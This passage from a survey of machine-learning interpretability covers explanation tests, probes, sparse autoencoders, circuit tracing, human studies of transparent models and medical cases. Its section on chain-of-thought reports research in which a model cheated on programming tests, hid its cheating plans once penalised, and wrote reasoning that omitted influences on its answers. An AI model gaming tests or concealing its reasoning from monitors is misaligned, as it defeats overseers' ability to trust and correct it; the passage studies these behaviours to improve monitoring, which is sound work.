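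Real inputs usually aren't independent, and this affects which explanation method does best. SHAP was slightly less faithful than PDP on artificial data with independent inputs, but clearly more faithful on the real data.

The study also shows that a test of explanations can easily mislead. SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's prediction, so a test that rebuilds new predictions by averaging these totals over similar cases would give the same result even if the individual contributions were invented. Selbæk and Hammer's own test did better, because its score fell below that of always guessing the average when they shuffled the heights along each SHAP curve. Of the five established measures they tried, one usually gave better scores to shuffled curves than to the originals, and two usually gave better scores to explanations with added noise.

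Their test doesn't measure whether people can understand an explanation, so forty accurate curves would score well even if nobody could understand them all.

### Finding a representation and testing it

An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the same intermediate steps. For example, one could predict whether the staircase light is on by counting the switches that are up and checking whether the number is odd. This method predicts the output of any network that has learned the pattern, but it explains a particular network only if that network computes something equivalent to the count.

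Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such intermediate steps. One of its simplest tools is a linear probe. To test whether a language model represents harmful intent, researchers might collect 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and record the model's activations, h, at one layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for harmful prompts and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information about harmful intent.

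A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore set two further conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation. Removing the information must make the model worse at a task that depends on it, and inserting the information where it doesn't belong must cause a predictable mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats probe results as clues that researchers have to follow up with interventions. These include ablation, which removes part of the activations; activation patching, which copies activations from one input to another; and steering, which strengthens or weakens a chosen direction in the activations.

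For example, the network that stores three topics in two neurons represents sport as (1, 0), cooking as (−0.5, 0.87) and law as (−0.5, −0.87). If researchers replace its activations on a recipe with those from a match report, it should continue as though the text were about sport, perhaps by making "goal" more likely than "garlic".

Ablation is harder to interpret. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the sport direction, and a match report's sport reading falls from 1 to 0. But it also changes the values for a recipe to (0, 0.87), so its cooking reading falls from 1 to 0.76. A researcher who saw only that the network performed worse on recipes might wrongly conclude that it uses its representation of sport to recognise cooking. Researchers therefore have to check what else an intervention changes when features share neurons.

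### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. Sparse autoencoders became popular because they promised a list of a model's features without anyone having to label examples. A basic one computes

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

where f lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild the activations h. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training chooses W, b, D and c to minimise

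‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

so the features must rebuild the activations accurately while λ discourages using many at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents.

The features change between training runs, and they also leave out a lot. In a 2024 forum post, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when ĥ replaces h at a single layer. He found that it usually did no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He pointed out that papers hid this by reporting the share of the loss an autoencoder recovered, which can look high even when the model has become much worse.

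A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations accurately without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. This is possible because mixtures of the true features can also add up to the right activations, just as rotated factors can reproduce a set of test scores.

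In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Because of this and related results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) thought at first that sparse autoencoders were good at revealing misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simpler methods. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary probes, even in difficult conditions where they might have had an advantage.

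These studies don't rule out other uses. Still, if autoencoders had found the features a model itself uses, we would expect them to help with at least some of these tasks.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing uses similar features to study how a model gets from one step to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse features to imitate the model's blocks of neurons, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They dropped the small contributions to produce a diagram of the main steps for a single prompt.

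In one example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this on the original model by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the state as an intermediate step, because the intervention had the effect expected if the replaced features represented Texas.

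The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram also covers just one prompt, so they would need many diagrams to learn how the model usually answers questions about capitals.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped establish this view, but in October 2026 he argued that it was mostly wrong. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape they share.

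Cammarata says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most such mixtures arise as a neuron's role gradually expands during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated patterns.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate half of the neuron. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Part of the increase comes from better tools and newer models, but the 90% estimate also depends on what counts as one function and how far researchers look into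 weak activations. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also silenced neurons and replaced their strong activations with values guessed from the descriptions. The replacements undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

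The replacement test is better evidence than the 95% accuracy, because a description can do well in a balanced test and still be a poor guide to which passages of ordinary text activate the neuron. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron, and the predictions are right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Out of 100,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but wrongly pick out 4,995 others.

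Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That rise is larger than it sounds, because even large increases in computing power reduce the loss only slightly. In Guide Labs' curves for small models without concepts, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by 13%. On such a curve, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to training with nearly 40% less compute. The conversion is rough, since Qwen is a very different model, but it suggests that the weak activations matter too.

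*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study, repeated this measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Someone trying to explain a single prediction would therefore have more neurons to follow in the larger model, even if each one were easy to describe.

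Other researchers were more critical. Newsroom America reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputed the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

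Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition mainly in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has much more need to compress information, and that if neurons were compressed as well, interference between features would cause too many errors. If this is right, researchers could learn what each neuron does and still struggle to read the information that passes between neurons.

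### Different things to know about a network

People can know every weight in a network and still not understand it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* helps explain why by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the code ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

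Engineers who run a language model can read the code that multiplies its weights and record every number the model computes for a prompt. They lack mainly functional transparency, because they don't know what rule the weights implement. Lindsey and colleagues' diagram for the Dallas prompt describes part of one run. It suggests a general rule for finding capitals, but the researchers would have to test the rule on other prompts.

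In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, the philosopher Anders Søgaard (2024) calls a network inference-opaque if experts can't say why its inputs lead to its outputs, and training-opaque if they can't say how the training data produced its parameters. He then asks which properties of neural networks would make small, transparent models, such as decision trees, opaque.

Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to cause inference-opacity. Training-opacity arises when the result of training depends on the order of the examples. Internal variables with no defined meaning cause neither kind of opacity. Søgaard compares such variables to mass, which is the product of volume and density. A small decision tree that used mass would still be easy to follow, even if someone had to work out that one of its numbers was the product of two others.

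If Søgaard is right, people don't need identified representations to understand a small model. The two-unit loan network partly supports him, because a loan officer can work through its sums even though h₂ has no name. But the sums explain a decision about a borrower only because the inputs have known meanings.

People can't work through all the calculations in a large network, so they need a shorter description of it. Søgaard compares this to summarising a book, where a shorter summary has to leave out more. Removing 19 out of every 20 parameters often reduces performance only slightly, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000. Identified representations let people replace many numbers with one idea, as when researchers label a set of activations "Texas". They aren't logically necessary for understanding, but it is hard to see how anyone could describe a large network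 briefly without them.

### Whether to start with the parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers are studying models at too small a scale. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they think that if a paragraph could explain those weights, engineers could probably build a far smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

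They support this with several disappointing results. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of a network with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers took months to find the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

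Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. For example, researchers might look for a direction in that activity that distinguishes honest from dishonest answers, then strengthen it. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that networks often keep most of their abilities when researchers remove whole layers, so the overall pattern may matter more than any one component.

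Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is strong against hoping for a complete explanation that people could hold in their heads. It is weaker against partial explanations, because an engineer could find out why a model gives one dangerous answer without describing the rest of the model. Researchers would also still need to identify representations. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they know what temperature and pressure measure. Likewise, researchers who call a direction "honesty" need to check that it doesn't represent politeness or confidence instead. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with other researchers about the size of the units that people should try to identify.

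Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful about detailed study. He argues that neural networks are deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. He also gives two examples of analysis leading to better models. In 2013, researchers examined an image classifier with a new method and used the results to improve it to the best performance of its time. Later, the discovery of a copying mechanism in language models led to better designs for other kinds of network.

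Potts concedes that he can point to no comparable success in AI safety. When the chatbot GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not need to find a circuit in the network. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on teams that try to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

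Both sides' arguments depend on whether the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. This is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network uses to handle new cases, and they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply, in effect, that such algorithms may not exist in a form people can understand. The Dallas example shows that some do, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain other prompts, perhaps because the tools are poor or because the model's methods are too complicated.

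Even when people understand a model's concept, they may not be able to put it into words. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind took concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters using puzzles instead of descriptions. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they understood some of the ideas behind the moves. It is hard to tell how complete their understanding was, but the experiment suggests that a representation without a name can still be useful to people.

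### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without identifying any internal representations because it is in ordinary language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify a chain of thought as an explanation of the whole AI system, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the network inside it.

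Familiar words may not mean what they seem to mean, as with the sentence variables that Bengio and colleagues propose. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, some features estimated the total while others computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

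In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. On average, it appeared 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

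These figures show that if the text doesn't mention a reason, that is weak evidence that the reason played no part. They don't show that the written steps are useless, since a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, which is harder with a long calculation. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on hard enough tasks, models have to store intermediate results in the text. The written reasoning is then part of the computation, and researchers can test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

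Keeping the reasoning readable may mean giving up some ways of training a model. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote out its plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning about cheating during training, the model learned to hide its plans and went on cheating. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training on the content of the reasoning, even if such training would improve the model's behaviour in the short term.

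In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that part of this tax can be extra computing power. Longer reasoning generally made it easier for a monitor to work out what a model was doing. Developers could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and get similar ability with reasoning that was easier to monitor, but the smaller model used more computing power in total to produce its answers.

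## Experiments on whether people understand transparent models

Researchers often decide for themselves which models are easy to understand. Kruschel and colleagues judged the readability of their own GAM plots, and Lipton's simulatability describes what a person could do with a model, not what people do in practice. Experimenters have tested people's understanding by asking them to work out what a model's hidden variables mean, predict its output, rate how clear it seems, and use its advice while watching for mistakes. People can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

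### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of hidden topics. Each topic gives every word a probability, so a topic in which "artist", "gallery" and "museum" are likely is probably about art. Training doesn't name the topics, so readers have to guess what each one represents, much as Wentworth described for Bayesian networks without labels.

Researchers had generally assumed that the topics meant something to people. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested this with two tasks. In one, called word intrusion, people see six words and pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the topic's most probable words, and the sixth is improbable in that topic but probable in another. If the topic makes sense, the intruder should be obvious, like "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow".

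In topic intrusion, people see an article's title and first few sentences, along with four topics represented by eight words each. Three are the topics the model gives the most weight in that article, and people have to find the fourth, which doesn't belong. This tests whether the model's topics for an article match a reader's judgment of what it covers.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, attempted each task. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model had put it in the topic.

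The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually predicted unseen articles best. In the largest Wikipedia test, it gave the words that actually appeared an average rank of 852 out of 15,273, compared with 930 for the standard method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). But its topics did worst with the human judges. Models that predicted better tended to produce less meaningful topics.

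The test itself may explain part of this, because a correlated topic model can have several closely related topics, and an intruder from one of them is harder to spot. The result is therefore better evidence that accurate predictions don't guarantee meaningful variables than that builders must choose between the two.

### Scores that stand in for people

Human judges take time and money, so researchers replaced them with scores that a computer can calculate. The usual one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures whether a topic's top words tend to appear near one another in a large collection of text. For two words a and b, it is

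log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a) is the share of short passages that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "painting" and "gallery" each appear in 1% of passages. If they appear together in 0.5%, which is 50 times as often as chance would predict, the score is 0.74. If they appear together only as often as chance would predict, it is 0.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers on topic models that use neural networks. Every paper claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had systematically tested this with people.

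Hoyle and colleagues then compared two neural models with LDA, using at least 15 online workers per topic. They calculated that the eight workers per topic used in the 2009 study were too few to detect differences reliably. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but they rated the words in LDA's topics as more closely related. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between models did not appear in the human judgments.

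One reason is that NPMI gives higher scores to obscure topics. Workers said they knew most of the words 70% of the time for the winning neural model and over 90% of the time for the other two models.

The human tests also have a weakness, because whether people can work out what a latent variable represents depends on what they already know. For one LDA topic, which included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", only 23% of workers found the intruder, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Yet the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the New York Times prints property listings.

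This matters for specialists, who are the main users of topic models. For *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) recruited ten philosophy undergraduates to judge six kinds of topic model fitted to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Five students looked for intruder words, and the other five decided whether sets of eight words came from one topic or two. Across nearly 4,000 answers, the results for word intrusion and an automatic coherence score again did not always match. The students knew the field's vocabulary better than most online workers would, but they weren't using the topics for their own research.

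Language models seem to be better substitutes for human judges. According to *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), Stammbach and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model's ratings matched people's better than the older scores did, and that it detected intruders almost as accurately as people. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topics from sparse autoencoder features, a language model's ranking of topic models was much the same as people's. However, a language model's vocabulary includes far more obscure words than most people's, so it may give high ratings to topics that their intended readers wouldn't understand.

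### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Topic experiments test whether people can make sense of a model's parts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people can do with a whole model. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 American Mechanical Turk workers estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

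All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. Some were given a model that used all eight facts, and others a model that used only two, adding $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The two models made the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

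In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This let the researchers measure three abilities:

- *Simulating the model:* how close was the participant's guess to the model's prediction?
- *Following good advice:* how close was the participant's own estimate to the model's prediction for ten ordinary apartments?
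- *Catching mistakes:* how far did the participant move away from the model's prediction for two unusual apartments that it overpriced?

People were best at simulating the model when it had two visible weights. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who saw this version gave estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing those predictions, probably because they had learned its weights. But people who saw eight weights were worse at simulating the model than people who saw none. A linear model with eight inputs is small for machine learning, and anyone could work out its predictions with a calculator, but eight weights were apparently too many for people estimating prices by eye.

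Being able to simulate the model didn't make people follow it more. For ordinary apartments, people who could see the weights of a two-input model stayed about as close to its predictions as people using an eight-input model with hidden weights, although they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Most people would have done better to accept the model's predictions, which were more accurate on average than their own estimates.

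Seeing the model's weights made people worse at catching its mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, and people who could see the weights made the worst.

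The other three experiments helped to explain why. In the second, the researchers cut all the prices to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and got much the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

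Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight people gave the predictions was about the same for the visible model with two weights and the hidden model with eight inputs. It also made no difference whether participants thought the hidden model's advice came from a model or a human expert. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at catching its mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

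In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't see them when neither group was warned, but the groups did not differ significantly when both were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment.

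More generally, simulating a model and finding its errors are different skills, because someone who simulates a model perfectly will reproduce its errors. To recognise an error, they also need some independent idea of the right answer, such as knowing that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. Khripin could predict when the green-pixel tree detector would fail because he knew about trees as well as the code.

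The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and they used one type of model for one task. The experiments therefore don't show whether experience would remove the effect. An estate agent might notice the three bathrooms without a warning, but agents who price dozens of apartments a day could still miss unusual ones.

### Teachers and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in school education and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The education group used models that predicted whether Portuguese students would fail their final year of secondary school, and the property group used models that predicted whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

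Each person used one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP explanations. They had to predict the model's output for one student or house, and to name the input that had the most influence on the model's output overall.

Neither task showed a significant difference between transparent and opaque models, but participants found the transparent ones more confusing. They did worst at identifying the most important input with the decision tree, because many chose the check at the top of the tree even when another input mattered more. Bell and colleagues concluded that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works, as most people do with televisions.

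The experiment supports this only weakly. Everyone, including people who used the opaque model, saw a summary of which inputs mattered most overall, and this summary answered one of the two questions. People who saw the tree diagram had another place to look, which could mislead them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this question was also confusing, because people saw one student's details but had to answer about the model in general.

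Predicting the model's output was a better test, but participants could partly rely on what they already knew. A teacher might expect any sensible model to predict that a student with many absences will fail. In each field, participants gave only about 160 answers per task for each class of model, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

The averages may also obscure differences between people who were confused by the model and people who weren't. People reported confusion about a third of the time. In the education study, confused people were generally worse at predicting the verdict, except when they used the random forest without SHAP, which gave the least to read. Among people who weren't confused, those with more information did better. Extra detail may therefore help some people and overwhelm others, although some people may have reported confusion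 because they found the task hard for other reasons.

Bell and colleagues add that opaque models may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. They found the clearest accuracy gap in housing. When each model selected the quarter of houses it scored highest, 85% of XGBoost's selections were correct, compared with 78% for the best transparent model. But participants never used XGBoost. They used a random forest, whose selections were 78% correct, the same as the decision tree's.

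A later user study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), also found that complete information can be less useful than a good summary. People answered questions about what an explanation stated better when it showed the importance of each input or a plot of the model's decisions than when it showed the model's full structure. Seeing the full structure first didn't consistently help them with the other explanations.

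The study is also about people's tendency to read more into an explanation than it contains. For example, a loan applicant might understand that one fewer late payment would have changed the model's decision, but wrongly conclude that debt didn't affect it.

### Models that seem clear

Some researchers ask people how understandable a model seems instead of testing what they understand. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked 201 medical students to rate how well each of several models explained a prediction, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). About half the students saw models that predicted heart disease from a table of patient data, and the rest saw models that detected tumours in brain scans.

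The table lists the models in the usual textbook order, from most to least explainable. A support vector machine separates cases with a boundary, which was curved in this study.

| Model | Median rating, heart disease | Median rating, brain scans | Accuracy, heart disease | Accuracy, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 | 63% | 44% |
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 | 74% | 58% |
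| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 | 82% | 66% |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 | 78% | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 2 | 84% | 89% |

The students' ratings fell into three groups. Trees and forests came first, linear regression and the support vector machine came next, and the neural network came last. An earlier study by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), which used four data sets, likewise found that users perceived a much less gradual trade-off than people had assumed.

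The random forest's high rating shows the weakness of this measure. Each forest had 100 trees with equal votes, but the students didn't see them all and instead judged a display that looked like a decision tree. Breiman, by contrast, gave random forests an F for interpretability.

The ratings for brain scans raise a similar doubt. The inputs were individual pixels, so Herm and colleagues expected the type of model not to affect the ratings, but the students still preferred the tree-based models. They may have been responding to the familiar shape of a tree, even though the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about a tumour.

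The accuracy figures are also a poor guide to how accurate transparent models can be on such scans. The linear regression was right less often than a model that always answered "no tumour", which would have been right for 55% of the scans.

In a second survey, 98 people rated explanations of the same neural network's decisions about brain scans. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 when the display showed which areas the network generally relied on, and 6 when it either highlighted the area that mattered for that scan or showed similar scans. People seem to prefer explanations of individual cases to explanations of the whole model. However, highlighted areas have the same limits as the saliency maps that Rudin criticised.

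Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perception, not understanding or performance. They assume that the three are correlated, but the apartment experiments suggest otherwise, since people who felt more confident in the small visible model made no better use of it. Ratings may still help a hospital predict whether doctors will agree to use a model.

### Testing whether names help

A model's inputs can have names that people still don't understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" are too low. Most applicants know what income is, but few know how a bank measures character.

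They therefore asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two data sets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about identifying smokers from medical measurements. The questions covered what each input meant, how someone would measure it, and how it related to the outcome. Their method finds the ten inputs most useful for prediction, then keeps the five that people understand best. The resulting models remained accurate, which suggests that builders can sometimes replace an obscure input with a clearer one without losing much accuracy.

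However, the people who rated the inputs were not necessarily potential users of the models, and Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested the resulting explanations on users. Someone who says they understand "income" may still be unable to predict how the model uses it.

A more direct experiment would give two groups the same decision tree, but show one group the real feature names and the other codes such as q7. Both groups should be able to simulate the tree, because they can follow the same checks. But the group with codes should find it much harder to notice an unreasonable rule, because they couldn't compare it with what they know about the world. None of the experiments on predictive models described here made this comparison. The same design could test whether the names in Steerling-8B's concept library help people predict or correct its output.

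### Who reads the model, and when

In the apartment experiments, transparency helped the researchers themselves find errors in the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that the model would overprice. They could see from its weights that it added $350,000 for every extra bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they knew to use apartments with few bedrooms and many bathrooms. They note that finding such apartments would have been harder with an opaque model.

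The researchers were looking for weaknesses in the model, while the participants were trying to price one apartment at a time. A bank could divide the work similarly, with an analyst reading the model and correcting unreasonable rules before anyone used it, while loan officers concentrated on the applicants. Experiments that show a model only to the people who use its predictions would not measure the benefit of these corrections.

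It is harder to say how well experienced professionals would do with a transparent model in their own work. The education workers in Bell and colleagues' study spent an average of about nine minutes on the whole survey, and their answers did not affect real students. A teacher who used the same decision tree every week could learn how it usually behaves and compare its predictions with the students' outcomes. The teacher might also stop checking it carefully if it was usually right.

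Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, showing the model's details only on request, and warning users about unusual cases. The researchers chose the unusual cases themselves in their experiment, but a working system would need another program to find them, and users might become less alert to any it missed.

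## Transparent and opaque models in medicine, courts and science

Hospitals, courts and laboratories use models for years, unlike the participants in these experiments, and their experience can reveal problems that no experimenter thought to test. But people tend to write up striking cases, which can prove that a problem is possible but not how common it is.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project team still chose logistic regression because they considered the networks too risky to use on real patients.

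The reason came from a third program, which learned if-then rules from the same records. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to the AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the project's doctors about this rule at its next meeting, and they said the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

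Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that 20% of those with asthma would die without intensive care but only 5% die with it. If nearly all patients with asthma get intensive care, about 5% of them will die, and an accurate model trained on their records will predict that asthma patients have a lower risk than average. A hospital that used this prediction to send them home would withhold the care that had kept their death rate low.

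The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could fix it by changing one weight. They assumed that the neural networks had learned it too, and knew of ways to correct them, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

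Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. This time they used a GAM with terms for pairs of inputs, the same type of model as an EBM. They also tried to predict which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
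|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison did not include a newly trained neural network. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, so they would roughly match the GAM with pairs. The test set had only about 470 deaths, so the GAM's small lead over the boosted trees may be due to chance, but there is no sign that using a readable model reduced accuracy here.

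The GAM learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had not recognised either of these two problems, even though it had readable models too. A readable model gives people a chance to find its faults, but they can still miss them.

Some of the curves exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve barely changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues looked into this and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because hospitals had entered normal rates as zero.

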